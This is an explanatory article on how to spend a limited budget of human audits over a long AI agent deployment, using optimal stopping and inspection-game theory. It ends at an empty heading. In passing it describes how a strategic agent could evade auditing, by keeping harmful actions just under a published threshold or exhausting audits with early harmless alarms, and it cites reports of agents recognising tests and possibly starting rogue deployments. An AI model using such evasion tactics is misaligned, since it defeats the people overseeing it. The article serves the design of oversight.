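# Spending a limited budget of human audits over a long AI deployment: optimal stopping and inspection games

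## The problem: many suspicious actions and few human audits

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that studies when to act if options appear one at a time and do not stay available. Its usual examples are a house seller who must take or refuse each offer as it comes, and an investor choosing the day to exercise a share option. Inspection games are a part of game theory in which an inspector can make only a few visits and the other side would like to break the rules on a day without one. Mathematicians developed most of both theories for purposes unrelated to AI, but they are now relevant to it because companies let AI agents (language models with tools for running code, editing files or sending messages) work for long stretches while people check only a little of what the agents do.

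Suppose a software company gives an AI agent three months of maintenance work. An automatic monitor reads every action and assigns it a suspicion score, an estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful. Over the three months, the monitor flags 1,000 actions. An audit, which is a careful human review of one flagged action, takes an engineer most of a morning, and the company can spare twenty mornings. The flagged actions arrive one by one, and a person or a rule must decide whether to audit each one before the next arrives. The problem is how to choose which twenty to audit.

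### How scarce human review is

The figures in that example are invented, but the shortage is real and visible in the public records of open-source projects. AI agents propose changes to these projects as pull requests, which the maintainers who run a project can discuss, reject or merge into the shared code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews on 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in reasonably popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and other AI tools were the only reviewers of another 23%. Humans took a recorded part in the remaining 16% or so. That share overstates human review, since more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent and some of the rest just said "thanks". But it also misses maintainers who read a change and merge it without recording a review.

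It isn't clear that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects where both agents and humans had opened pull requests, Duma and colleagues' counts show human participation of about 30% for the agents' pull requests and 31% for the humans'. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found a large gap: among outside contributors with no right to change the project directly, an agent's pull request had 64% lower odds of human review than a person's. The samples differ, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The same paper also measured timing for agents' pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the infrastructure that deploys it. Between 43% and 56% of these, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. Those that people did review waited roughly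 16 to 50 hours.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that got no review fell steadily over its observation period. Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with only 25% of their bug fixes. For human contributors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The data are observational, but maintainers seem to be saving their attention for the changes they think are riskier, which an audit policy is meant to do deliberately.

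Asking a person to approve every step does not remove the shortage. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. Theirs is a position paper, but users' behaviour fits it. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, 80 involved people who had switched on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, draws the conclusion that oversight is a problem of allocation as well as detection: "human attention is finite, and the guard's escalation policy spends it". (An escalation is the act of sending an action to audit. Tired reviewers also get worse at the job, a complication that the basic model leaves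 out.)

### The model

Write *n* for the number of flagged actions that will arrive before the deployment ends, the horizon, and *B* for the number of audits available, the audit budget. In the example *n* is 1,000 and *B* is 20. Each flagged action *i* has an audit value *X*ᵢ, the harm that an audit of it would avert on average:

*X* = (probability that the action is harmful) × (harm if it is) × (chance that the reviewer notices)

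Suppose the agent wants to delete a set of old backups. The monitor assigns a 2% chance of harm, losing the wrong backups would cost $500,000, and a reviewer would have a 60% chance of spotting the mistake. The audit value is then *X* = 0.02 × $500,000 × 0.6 = $6,000. A refund with a 30% chance of being wrong according to the monitor, $10,000 at stake, and a 90% chance that a reviewer would catch the error has an audit value of $2,700. The refund is fifteen times as suspicious, but auditing it is worth less than half as much. So auditing the actions with the highest suspicion scores does not, in general, avert the most harm.

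In this formula, we assume that the audit comes early enough for a reviewer who notices the problem to stop it, and that the overseer knows all three factors when the action arrives. Real estimates of all three are rough, but the theory is easier to follow if *X* is known at first. For now, the overseer's aim is to maximize the expected sum of *X* over the audited actions. Other reasonable aims lead to different audits.

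The fixed budget makes the problem hard. Without it, each action could be considered separately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study that simpler case, in which an AI agent chooses whether to act or escalate the decision to a human. Escalating has a labour cost, *c*ₗ, and acting wrongly has a higher cost, *c*ᵥᵥ. Expected cost is lowest if the agent escalates whenever its probability of being right falls below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the cut-off is 75% for every decision, however many came before it.

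With a limited budget, using an audit now means giving up a later one, and the value of that later audit changes over the deployment. If one audit is left and 500 flagged actions are still to come, the $6,000 backup deletion may well be a poor use of it. If no more actions are to come, the $2,700 refund is worth checking, as is any other action with a positive *X*. The natural form of policy is therefore to audit when *X* exceeds a threshold that depends on how much time and budget remain.

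### When letting an action pass is final

This matters only if the overseer cannot come back to an action later. A decision is irrevocable when nobody can change it once the next action has arrived. If the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, an audit the following week can establish what happened but cannot get the file back. Spending an audit is also irrevocable, since the engineer cannot recover the morning spent on it, whether or not the review found anything.

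Suppose instead that the monitor keeps logs and that every flagged action can wait, or that staff can fully reverse its effects. Then the company should let all 1,000 accumulate, rank them by *X* and audit the top twenty, because no other set of twenty has a higher total *X*. This takes only sorting, so the company doesn't need stopping theory.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic was measuring its own traffic and used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. It also looked at calls one at a time, so it could not detect a series of reversible steps whose combined effect is irreversible. If the figure is roughly right, though, most flagged actions belong in a batch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar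 division, in which automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people review high-impact or irreversible ones, within a stated maximum load per reviewer. The stopping problem then has a smaller *n*, but the actions it covers are more dangerous.

Many actions are only partly reversible. A maintainer can undo a merged pull request, but not whatever a deployment script did in the meantime. Soualhi and Suleiman report that unreviewed changes were merged within about half an hour, while reviewed ones waited most of a day or longer, which suggests that an auditor can have little time to act before a merge.

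A company can hold flagged actions in a queue so that the overseer can compare them before choosing which to audit, though this slows the agent down. In the running example, holding each action until the evening would give the overseer about eleven to compare per day. The overseer would still face the same stopping problem, but with one decision per day instead of one per action. With only twenty audits for some ninety evenings, the overseer must decide whether to spend one on today's most suspicious action without knowing what tomorrow's will be.

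### Stopping rules and the prophet

In the textbook version of optimal stopping there is a single choice to make, which here means *B* = 1. Values *X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ appear in order. A stopping rule tells the overseer at each step whether to take the current value or go on, using only the values seen so far and whatever the overseer knows beforehand about the ones to come. The optimal rule is the one with the highest expected value at the moment of stopping. With a larger budget the overseer stops *B* times, and the stream carries on after each. (Deciding when to halt a whole deployment is a different problem, because halting happens once and ends the stream, while an audit uses up one unit of budget and leaves the agent running.)

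Suppose an overseer has one audit for two flagged actions, each worth 0, 6 or 12 thousand dollars with equal probability, independently of the other. If the overseer passes on the first, the second is worth 6 on average. So the overseer should audit the first if it is worth 12 and pass if it is worth 0. At 6, either choice gives the same expected value. The overall expected value is (12 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8 thousand dollars.

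The usual benchmark for the overseer's average of 8 is the prophet, an imaginary overseer who sees all the values in advance and audits the largest. The larger of the two values is 12 with probability 5/9, 6 with probability 3/9 and 0 otherwise, so the prophet gets 8.67 on average. The real overseer gets about 92% of that. The shortfall comes entirely from cases where the first action is worth 6 and the overseer audits the less valuable of the two. No overseer can avoid it without knowing the second action's value in advance.

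That 92% holds for one particular distribution of values. Theorists usually want a guarantee, so they consider every distribution their model allows and report the lowest share of the prophet's expected result that a policy secures. This lowest share is called the competitive ratio. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what the model allows, because allowing more kinds of arrival can lower it but never raise it.

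A competitive ratio measures only the loss from having to choose audits without knowing what comes later. The prophet has foresight but the same small budget. If all 1,000 flagged actions had an audit value of $1,000, any policy that used its twenty audits would match the prophet, and both would leave untouched 98% of the harm that audits could avert. The prophet also foresees only audit values, not the truth about each action, so a bad monitor misleads the prophet too. Hiring more reviewers or building a better monitor may well matter more than improving the policy, but a competitive ratio can't be used to determine whether it does.

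### Arrivals by chance, or by design

The theory splits according to where the flagged actions come from.

One body of work assumes that suspicious actions arise by chance. Their values may be independent draws from a distribution that the overseer knows, or fixed numbers that appear in random order. Under this assumption, the agent can still do a great deal of damage by misreading instructions or deleting the wrong files, but it does not adjust the timing or size of its actions in response to the audit policy, so the overseer loses nothing by publishing its audit threshold.

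The other body of work assumes an agent that knows the policy and plans around it. Such an agent can exploit the same published threshold. If the rule is to audit everything worth more than $6,000, the agent can keep each harmful action at $5,900. It can also set off alarms with harmless actions early on, wait for the twenty audits to run out, and then do as it likes. This makes the problem a game, in which the overseer benefits from unpredictability that would be useless if suspicious actions arrived by chance.

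Today's agents may or may not fit the second description. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work on current systems, but that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down.

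An agent that can notice a test may not be able to work out an audit schedule and exploit it, so a fully strategic agent is an inference from these findings, though it seems reasonable to plan for one. Both assumptions can also hold for the same system at once, since an agent that schemes on rare occasions will make ordinary mistakes the rest of the time, and the overseer has one budget for both.

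## Three aims that call for different audits

An overseer who audits the actions with the highest *X* is trying to avert as much harm as possible on average. A company might instead want to catch the agent doing something harmful at least once, so that it knows whether to keep trusting it. Or it might accept many small losses as long as the three months pass without a disaster. These aims can favour different audits even if everyone agrees on the probabilities and the harms.

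### One audit and three candidates

Suppose for simplicity that the reviewer never misses a harmful action and always has time to stop it. Each flagged action has a probability *p* of being harmful and would do *h* thousand dollars of harm if it is. An overseer who wants to avert harm should maximize the sum of *X* = *p* × *h* over the audited actions.

An overseer who wants to catch an offender should maximize the chance that at least one audited action is harmful. If each action is harmful or harmless independently of the others, that chance is

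1 − Π(1 − *p*)

where Π stands for the product over the audited actions.

To avoid disaster, the overseer must first decide how much harm counts as one. Let *q* be the probability that an action causes a disaster, which equals *p* if *h* is large enough and 0 otherwise. A perfect reviewer stops every disaster among the audited actions, so the chance of getting through the deployment without one is

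Π(1 − *q*)

over the actions that nobody audits.

Suppose the overseer has one audit left and must choose which of three flagged actions to audit. Any harm of 20 or more counts as a disaster.

| Action audited | Expected harm averted | Chance of catching an offender | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (*p* = 0.60, *h* = 1) | 0.6 | 60% | 93.1% |
| B (*p* = 0.05, *h* = 20) | 1.0 | 5% | 98% |
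| C (*p* = 0.02, *h* = 60) | 1.2 | 2% | 95% |

C is the best audit for averting harm, A for catching an offender and B for avoiding disaster. B and C could both cause a disaster, and B is the likelier of the two to do so. It makes no difference that C would be three times as bad. The choice also depends on where the company draws the line. If only a harm of 50 or more is a disaster, the overseer should audit C, and if any harm at all is a disaster, A. (Picking the single largest value in a sequence is yet another aim, the one that secretary rules pursue.)

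When the aim is to catch an offender, audits have diminishing returns. Each audit raises the chance of at least one catch by its own *p* multiplied by the chance that all the others find nothing. If *p* = 0.1 for every audit, ten audits give a 65% chance of at least one catch, and ten more raise it only to 88%. If the aim were to avert harm, the second ten would be worth as much as the first.

Even the 88% assumes that whether one flagged action is harmful is independent of whether the others are. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the agent is working against the company, in which case every flagged action is harmful, and that otherwise none is. Each action still has *p* = 0.1, but twenty audits now have the same 10% chance of catching a harmful action as one audit. The overseer would do better to check one action and save the other nineteen audits.

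Financial auditors use discovery sampling to find at least one bad item. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, gives an example with 500 items, five (1%) of which contain errors. Evaluators who want a 95% chance of finding at least one error may have to check up to 225 items at random. They stop at the first error and may then extend the review to everything. By the same arithmetic, if ten of the 1,000 flagged actions in the running example were harmful, twenty random audits would have only about an 18% chance of catching at least one. An overseer with this aim therefore needs suspicion scores that separate harmful actions from the rest well.

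### Why a good total can still end in disaster

Most guarantees in this field concern totals. A competitive ratio is a share of the prophet's total. Online learning theory, which studies agents that learn while they act, usually bounds regret, the gap between a benchmark's total and the learner's. Neither kind of guarantee rules out disaster. Suppose the budget is ten audits and ten flagged actions are each certain to cause an equally bad disaster unless audited. The prophet audits all ten and prevents every disaster. An overseer who audits nine of them averts 90% as much harm as the prophet, but one disaster still happens.

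Small risks add up in the same way. If each of 1,000 independent actions has a 99% chance of being safe, the average is 99%, but the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the standard goal of online learning, which is for average regret to go to zero as the horizon grows. An agent can meet that goal while making any number of very harmful mistakes, so they require total regret to go to zero instead.

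A strong enough guarantee on a sum also gives a guarantee on the product. Suppose each action's score is its chance of passing without a disaster, and a benchmark scores at least as well as the policy on every action. Plaut and colleagues prove that the gap between the two products is never larger than the gap between the two sums. For example, if the benchmark is perfectly safe and the policy scores 0.99 and 0.98 on two actions, the sums differ by 0.03 and the products by 0.0298. An overseer who kept the gap between the sums below 0.03 for the whole deployment would therefore keep the policy's chance of disaster within three percentage points of the benchmark's.

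A competitive ratio for *X* provides nothing like this. *X* combines the probability of harm with its size. A policy that secures, say, half of the prophet's total can also fall further short of that total as the number of actions grows.

### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell work out when an agent can achieve the stricter goal with occasional human help. In their model, the agent faces *n* situations in turn, and in each it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened already. The product of the payoffs is therefore the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

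The agent never observes these payoffs, because people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. It can reuse them under an assumption called local generalization, which is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, copying the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*.

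The agent should become as safe as the mentor and also stop needing help, so both the regret and the rate of queries (queries divided by *n*) should go to zero as *n* grows. In general, this is impossible. The proof can be illustrated with a million situations spread evenly along a line of 10,000 equal sections, with 1,000 queries and *L* = 1. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of 0.0025% on average. An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to roughly 1 in 80,000, while the mentor is never in danger.

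The way out is to assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. More exactly, the mentor's policy must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and that an ordinary online learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. (The technical condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many arbitrary patterns of choices it can produce. A finite VC dimension, a weaker limit, is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any one region.)

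The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and shifts weight towards the policies that match the answers. This limits how often the agent would choose differently from the mentor. Before taking an action, the agent also asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took that action. This limits the risk from any one wrong choice. If situations vary along *m* dimensions, regret shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power −1/(2*m* + 1), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

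In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent's actions determine what comes next, including states from which it can't return, and it is never reset. The agent has to earn reward as well as stay safe. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each follows its own path from the same start. Under much the same assumptions, both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* to the power (2*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 2).

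This again guarantees only that average regret goes to zero, but that is more useful here because the total includes the reward lost after a mistake. An agent that ruins everything on its first step can lose almost *n* units of reward, so with a good mentor, early ruin must become unlikely as *n* grows. A catastrophe on the last step loses at most one unit, so the guarantee gives little protection against it.

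A hard budget *B* allows far fewer queries. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set *n* = 1,000, the 2025 rate comes to about 180 queries when situations vary along one dimension and about 730 when they vary along ten. These figures come from an upper bound, so an agent might need fewer, but the company in the running example has only twenty audits. The number of queries allowed under the 2025 rate also grows with *n*, whereas *B* is fixed however long the deployment lasts. With a fixed number of queries, the bound on the agent's mistakes grows in proportion to *n*, and the safety guarantee is lost.

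Under a fixed budget, each query also leaves one fewer for later, just as each audit does. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not account for this in its theorem, which covers agents that ask for advice if the estimated benefit, minus a margin for error, is at least the price of the query.

The mentor model also relies on the agent to ask for help. That suits an agent that makes honest mistakes, but one working against the company could choose not to ask, so in the basic model an overseer chooses the audits. A mentor's answer does help with similar situations later, while an audit in the basic model affects only the action under review. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has, and with many dimensions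 the number of queries grows almost as fast as *n*.

Later work treats safety and reward separately or does without the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves two results for an agent that hands control back to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the horizon, and its own policy does not trigger any given simply describable event before a mentor has. Because mentors can be too expensive at scale, Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. A company that had used up its audits could similarly block the most suspicious actions, though it would lose some useful work.

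### When one catch is worth more than the harm it averts

So far, an audit of a harmful action has been worth only the harm it stops. But it can also show that the agent is untrustworthy. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that catching a model trying to escape human control changes the situation substantially, and that the simplest response is to stop using the model. In that case, the audit also prevents any harm the agent would have done later.

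Let *V* be the later harm that the company averts, on average, by learning that the agent is untrustworthy. If any harmful action would reveal this, auditing A is worth 0.6 + 0.6*V* and auditing C is worth 1.2 + 0.02*V*. A becomes the better audit once *V* exceeds about 1.03, and it beats B as well. So a catch has to avert only slightly more than $1,000 of later harm for the overseer to prefer the action with the smallest stakes. (A catch may also deter an agent that plans ahead, which is a subject for inspection games.)

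Financial auditors reason similarly about fraud. Under the international standard *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), auditors who find a misstatement due to fraud must reconsider how far they can rely on the evidence they already have. According to the standard, fraud arises from pressure, opportunity or rationalization, so one instance "is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence". Even a small fraud can be significant if senior managers took part, because the auditors depend on what those managers tell them. But if employees have only stolen things of little value, the auditors may judge the theft clearly inconsequential and leave their plans unchanged.

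The same distinction seems to apply to AI agents, though this is an inference. An agent that falsifies a test report casts doubt on its other reports, even if that test hardly mattered, whereas one that misreads a refund policy has shown only that it misreads refund policies. Suppose A is a refund and only one in fifty harmful refunds would be deliberate, while C would be harmful only if the agent meant it to be. Auditing A then has a 1.2% chance of exposing an untrustworthy agent, compared with 2% for C, and C is the better audit on both counts. An overseer can't tell which case applies from a suspicion score that lumps mistakes together with sabotage.

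A catch is also worth less if the company would keep deploying the model anyway. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly deploy models that scheme against them, including the extreme case where evidence of scheming has no direct value. In that case *V* is zero and the overseer should go back to auditing C.

Finally, *V* falls as the deployment nears its end, because there is less future harm to avert. If stopping an untrustworthy agent would save $2 for each remaining flagged action, the overseer should audit A when more than about 517 remain and C when fewer do. This is a reason to use some audits early, when an overseer who counted only *X* might hold them back for actions with a larger *X*.

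## Thresholds when the distribution of audit values is known

Suppose the overseer wants to avert as much harm as possible and knows, perhaps from earlier deployments, how audit values are distributed. Each flagged action's *X* is an independent draw from that distribution. The overseer can then work out the best policy exactly using dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and then works backwards.

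### The value of keeping an audit

Let *V*(*m*, *b*) be the most harm the overseer can expect to avert with *m* flagged actions still to come and *b* audits left. (This *V* is unrelated to the *V* that stood for the later harm a catch averts.) If *m* or *b* is zero, so is *V*(*m*, *b*). Otherwise an action arrives with value *X*, and the overseer has two options. Auditing averts *X* and leaves *b* − 1 audits for the other *m* − 1 actions. Passing leaves all *b* audits for them. The overseer picks whichever is worth more, so

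*V*(*m*, *b*) = E[max(*X* + *V*(*m* − 1, *b* − 1), *V*(*m* − 1, *b*))]

where E is the average over possible values of *X*. Auditing is the better option exactly when *X* exceeds

*V*(*m* − 1, *b*) − *V*(*m* − 1, *b* − 1)

This difference is the value of keeping the audit, the extra harm the overseer could expect to avert later by having *b* audits instead of *b* − 1. In the earlier example of two actions, each worth $0, $6,000 or $12,000, the threshold for the first action is $6,000 because an audit kept for the second averts $6,000 of harm on average.

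Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, prove that the best threshold depends only on how many flagged actions and audits remain, not on the harm averted so far. (The multi-secretary problem is this same problem with job candidates in place of flagged actions.) For 1,000 flagged actions and twenty audits, there are at most 20,000 thresholds, all of which a laptop can compute before the deployment starts.

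The recursion also works if the distribution changes in a way the overseer knows about, for example because the company has scheduled its riskiest work for the last month. The overseer then computes a separate average for each arrival from that arrival's own distribution. Dropping the assumption that values are independent is harder, because if one harmful action makes others more likely, the overseer learns something about later values from earlier ones, and the thresholds have to depend on what has already happened.

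### Small cases worked by hand

Let *X* be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the overseer has one audit. If there is only one action, the overseer audits it and averts 0.5 on average. If there are two, the threshold for the first is therefore 0.5. Half the time, the first action exceeds this threshold, and auditing it averts 0.75 on average. Otherwise, the overseer audits the second action, which averts 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.625. In general, if *v* is the value of continuing, the average of the larger of *X* and *v* is (1 + *v*²)/2. Applying this formula repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.625, 0.695, 0.742 and 0.775 for one to five actions. With five actions, the prophet averts 0.833 on average, so the overseer averts 93% as much.

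Now take two audits and three arrivals. After the first arrival there will be two actions left. Two audits would be worth 1 (the overseer audits both) and one audit would be worth 0.625, so the first threshold is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The first action exceeds it with probability 0.625 and is then worth 0.6875 on average, and the remaining audit adds another 0.625. Otherwise, the overseer passes and averts 1 from the last two. The total is

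0.625 × (0.6875 + 0.625) + 0.375 × 1 = 1.195

The prophet averts 1.25 on average. To see where the difference comes from, suppose the values are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. The overseer audits the first action because 0.4 is above 0.375, and then the second because 0.9 is above 0.5. These two audits avert 1.3. The prophet would have skipped the first action and audited the other two, averting 1.5.

The same calculation gives these thresholds:

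| Actions left, counting the current one | 1 audit left | 2 audits left | 3 audits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds fall as time runs out because fewer actions remain on which a saved audit could be better used. Once there are as many audits as actions, the threshold is zero and the overseer should audit everything. Thresholds rise as the budget runs out because using one of several audits gives up only the least valuable of the later audits, while using the last one gives up the chance to audit the best action still to come. Every decision therefore moves the threshold. With five actions and two audits left, the threshold is 0.579. It falls to 0.500 if the overseer passes and rises to 0.695 if the overseer audits.

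With 1,000 actions and twenty audits, the first threshold is about 0.978, so the overseer starts by auditing roughly the top 2.2% of actions. If only one audit is left, the threshold is 0.996 with 500 actions to go, 0.963 with 50 and 0.742 with five. This policy gets more than 99% of the prophet's total. Uniform values make that easy, though, because the best twenty of 1,000 are all worth nearly 1 and it hardly matters if the overseer misses one and audits the twenty-first instead. (Guarantees that hold for every distribution are the business of prophet inequalities.)

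### When to be patient

Multiplying every audit value by ten also multiplies every threshold by ten, so the overseer audits the same actions. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (*Budgeting Discretion*, 2026) prove this for a closely related problem, in which a caseworker can override an algorithm's recommendations a limited number of times. They find that the timing of the overrides depends on the shape of the distribution.

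Suppose there is one audit for two actions, and the average audit value is $5,000. The threshold for the first action is $5,000, whatever the distribution. If values are uniform between 0 and $10,000, the overseer audits the first action half the time. But if an audit is worth $1,000 for 95% of actions and $81,000 for the other 5%, the average is still $5,000 and the overseer audits the first action only 5% of the time. Pokharel and colleagues find the same pattern with five overrides and twenty cases. When rare cases bring very large gains, the best policy uses most of the overrides near the end, and when gains are more alike, it uses them at a nearly constant rate.

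The harm from an AI agent's actions seems more likely to follow the first pattern, with many small mistakes and a few that could be very serious. If so, a good policy will look wasteful for much of the deployment, because the overseer will let moderately suspicious actions pass while most of the budget is unspent. This may not come naturally to people. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that the odds of a caseworker departing from the usual placement were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and that departures were also more common at the start of the fiscal year. Caseworkers may have been spending a limited budget early, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain these differences, and the data can't distinguish between the explanations.

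### The Budget-Ratio policy

A table of 20,000 thresholds is easy for a computer to use but hard for staff to follow or check. Arlotto and Gurvich's much simpler Budget-Ratio policy divides the number of audits left by the number of arrivals left and compares the result with a few fixed cut-offs. It applies when audit values come in a finite number of levels, such as low, medium and high.

The overseer audits actions at a level below the top only if the ratio of audits to arrivals reaches that level's cut-off. The cut-off is halfway between the probability that an action is above the level and the probability that it is at the level or above. With three equally likely levels, an action is above medium with probability 1/3 and at least medium with probability 2/3, so the cut-off for medium is 1/2. For low, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1, so the cut-off is 5/6. The overseer therefore audits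 only high actions when the ratio is below 1/2, high and medium actions when it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and all actions when it is at least 5/6.

In the running example, the levels would differ more in frequency. Suppose 1% of flagged actions are high, 4% are medium and 95% are low. The cut-offs are then 3% for medium and 52.5% for low. The overseer starts with twenty audits for 1,000 arrivals, a ratio of 2%, and so audits only high actions. These use about one audit per hundred arrivals, so the ratio rises. It reaches 3% about halfway through, with about fifteen audits left for 500 arrivals, and the overseer then begins to audit medium actions as well.

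From then on, the ratio stays near the 3% cut-off until close to the end. When it is above 3%, the overseer audits 5% of arrivals, which uses up the budget too fast to keep the ratio constant, so the ratio falls. When it is below 3%, the overseer audits 1% of arrivals and the ratio rises. As a result, the overseer rarely runs out of audits while many high actions are still to come.

The overseer could instead fix a plan in advance and never adjust it, auditing every high action and each medium action with probability 1/4. This plan calls for twenty audits on average, but the number varies. In about half of all deployments the budget runs out early, on average about two weeks before the end of the three months. If low actions are worth very little, the fixed plan falls about 9% short of the prophet's total, while the Budget-Ratio policy, by a rough calculation, falls about 2% short. Because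 the budget runs out, the fixed plan leaves nearly one high action unaudited per deployment, compared with about one every five deployments under the Budget-Ratio policy.

Arlotto and Gurvich prove that this advantage is general. For any distribution with finitely many values, the Budget-Ratio policy's expected loss relative to the prophet stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon or the budget, so the best policy's loss does too. By contrast, every non-adaptive policy (one that doesn't respond to how much budget it has used) has a loss that grows at least in proportion to √*n* when the budget covers all the high actions and some, but not all, of those between high and low.

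The fixed plan's total loss grows as √*n*, but it shrinks as a share of the harm averted. If the deployment were a hundred times as long, with a hundred times the budget, the plan's shortfall would be ten times as large, but it would drop from about 9% of the prophet's total to about 0.9%. Adapting to the remaining budget therefore makes the largest proportional difference in short deployments with few audits, like the company's in the running example.

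How the overseer paces the audits makes almost no difference when high actions clearly outnumber audits. If 5% of the 1,000 actions were high, there would be about fifty of them for twenty audits, and an overseer who audited the high ones until the budget ran out would almost always match the prophet. This is only because the model treats all fifty as equally valuable. If their values differed, a monitor that could rank actions within the top level would help more than better pacing.

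A policy can also spend its budget at the right rate and still audit the wrong actions. Arlotto and Gurvich examine an earlier policy that recalculates its plan after every arrival, so that on average the ratio of remaining budget to remaining arrivals stays where it started. If the budget is just enough for the high actions, random variation puts the ratio above that critical point about as often as below it, so the overseer audits some medium actions and misses some high ones. The Budget-Ratio policy avoids this because its cut-offs lie between the critical points and its ratio is pulled towards the cut-offs.

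### Where a bounded loss can still be large

The constant in Arlotto and Gurvich's theorem is proportional to the largest audit value and also depends on the probability of the rarest level. Both could make the constant large in AI oversight, where the worst actions are likely to be rare and very harmful. The computer scientist Robert Kleinberg gave them an example in which nearly all values are high or low and a few are in the middle. By the halfway point, the overseer has either audited many of the middle values or passed on many of them, but the right choice depends on how many high values will arrive later. No policy does well both when many arrive and when few do. When the horizon is long enough for this to matter, the loss grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the middle level.

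The Budget-Ratio policy also ignores how far apart the levels are. Suppose one audit is left for two actions, and each is worth 1, 2 or 12 with equal probability. The ratio is 1/2, so the policy audits a first action worth 2. The dynamic programme would skip it, since the second action is worth 5 on average. Such mistakes mostly happen near the end, so they hardly affect the total over a long deployment, but an overseer who can run the dynamic programme has no reason to make them.

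Real audit values would usually vary continuously, and then the loss is generally no longer bounded. For a uniform distribution, the best policy's loss grows like log *n* when the budget is a fixed share of the arrivals. Zhang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates*, proves that the loss can grow like (log *n*)² if the distribution has a gap, for example if actions are either trivial or serious with nothing in between. This can happen even when values are spread uniformly on each side of the gap. Both rates are still slow, since between a thousand arrivals and a million, log *n* doubles and (log *n*)² quadruples, while √*n* grows about 32-fold.

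Zhang's hard case arises when the budget equals the expected number of values above the gap. A company might choose this budget deliberately by hiring enough reviewers for the number of serious actions it expects. A simple policy would set the threshold so that the expected number of actions above it matches the remaining budget. That puts the threshold at the edge of the gap, where small random variation can move it from one group of values to the other. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, show that this policy performs badly and propose a more conservative one, which moves a threshold near the edge of a gap into the gap and audits only actions with values above it. When values are sparse near the gap, even the best policy's loss can grow like a power of *n*, though more slowly than √*n*.

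Besbes and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't require finding the gaps. At each arrival, a computer simulates many possible futures. For each one, it calculates the best total possible with hindsight if the current value is accepted, and the best total if it is rejected. It then makes the choice with the higher average. They prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the method does nearly as well as the best policy, and it beat the specialised policies in their numerical experiments. An overseer could presumably draw the simulated futures from the logs of earlier deployments, although this would work only as well as those logs predict the next deployment.

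### Pacing in language-model agents

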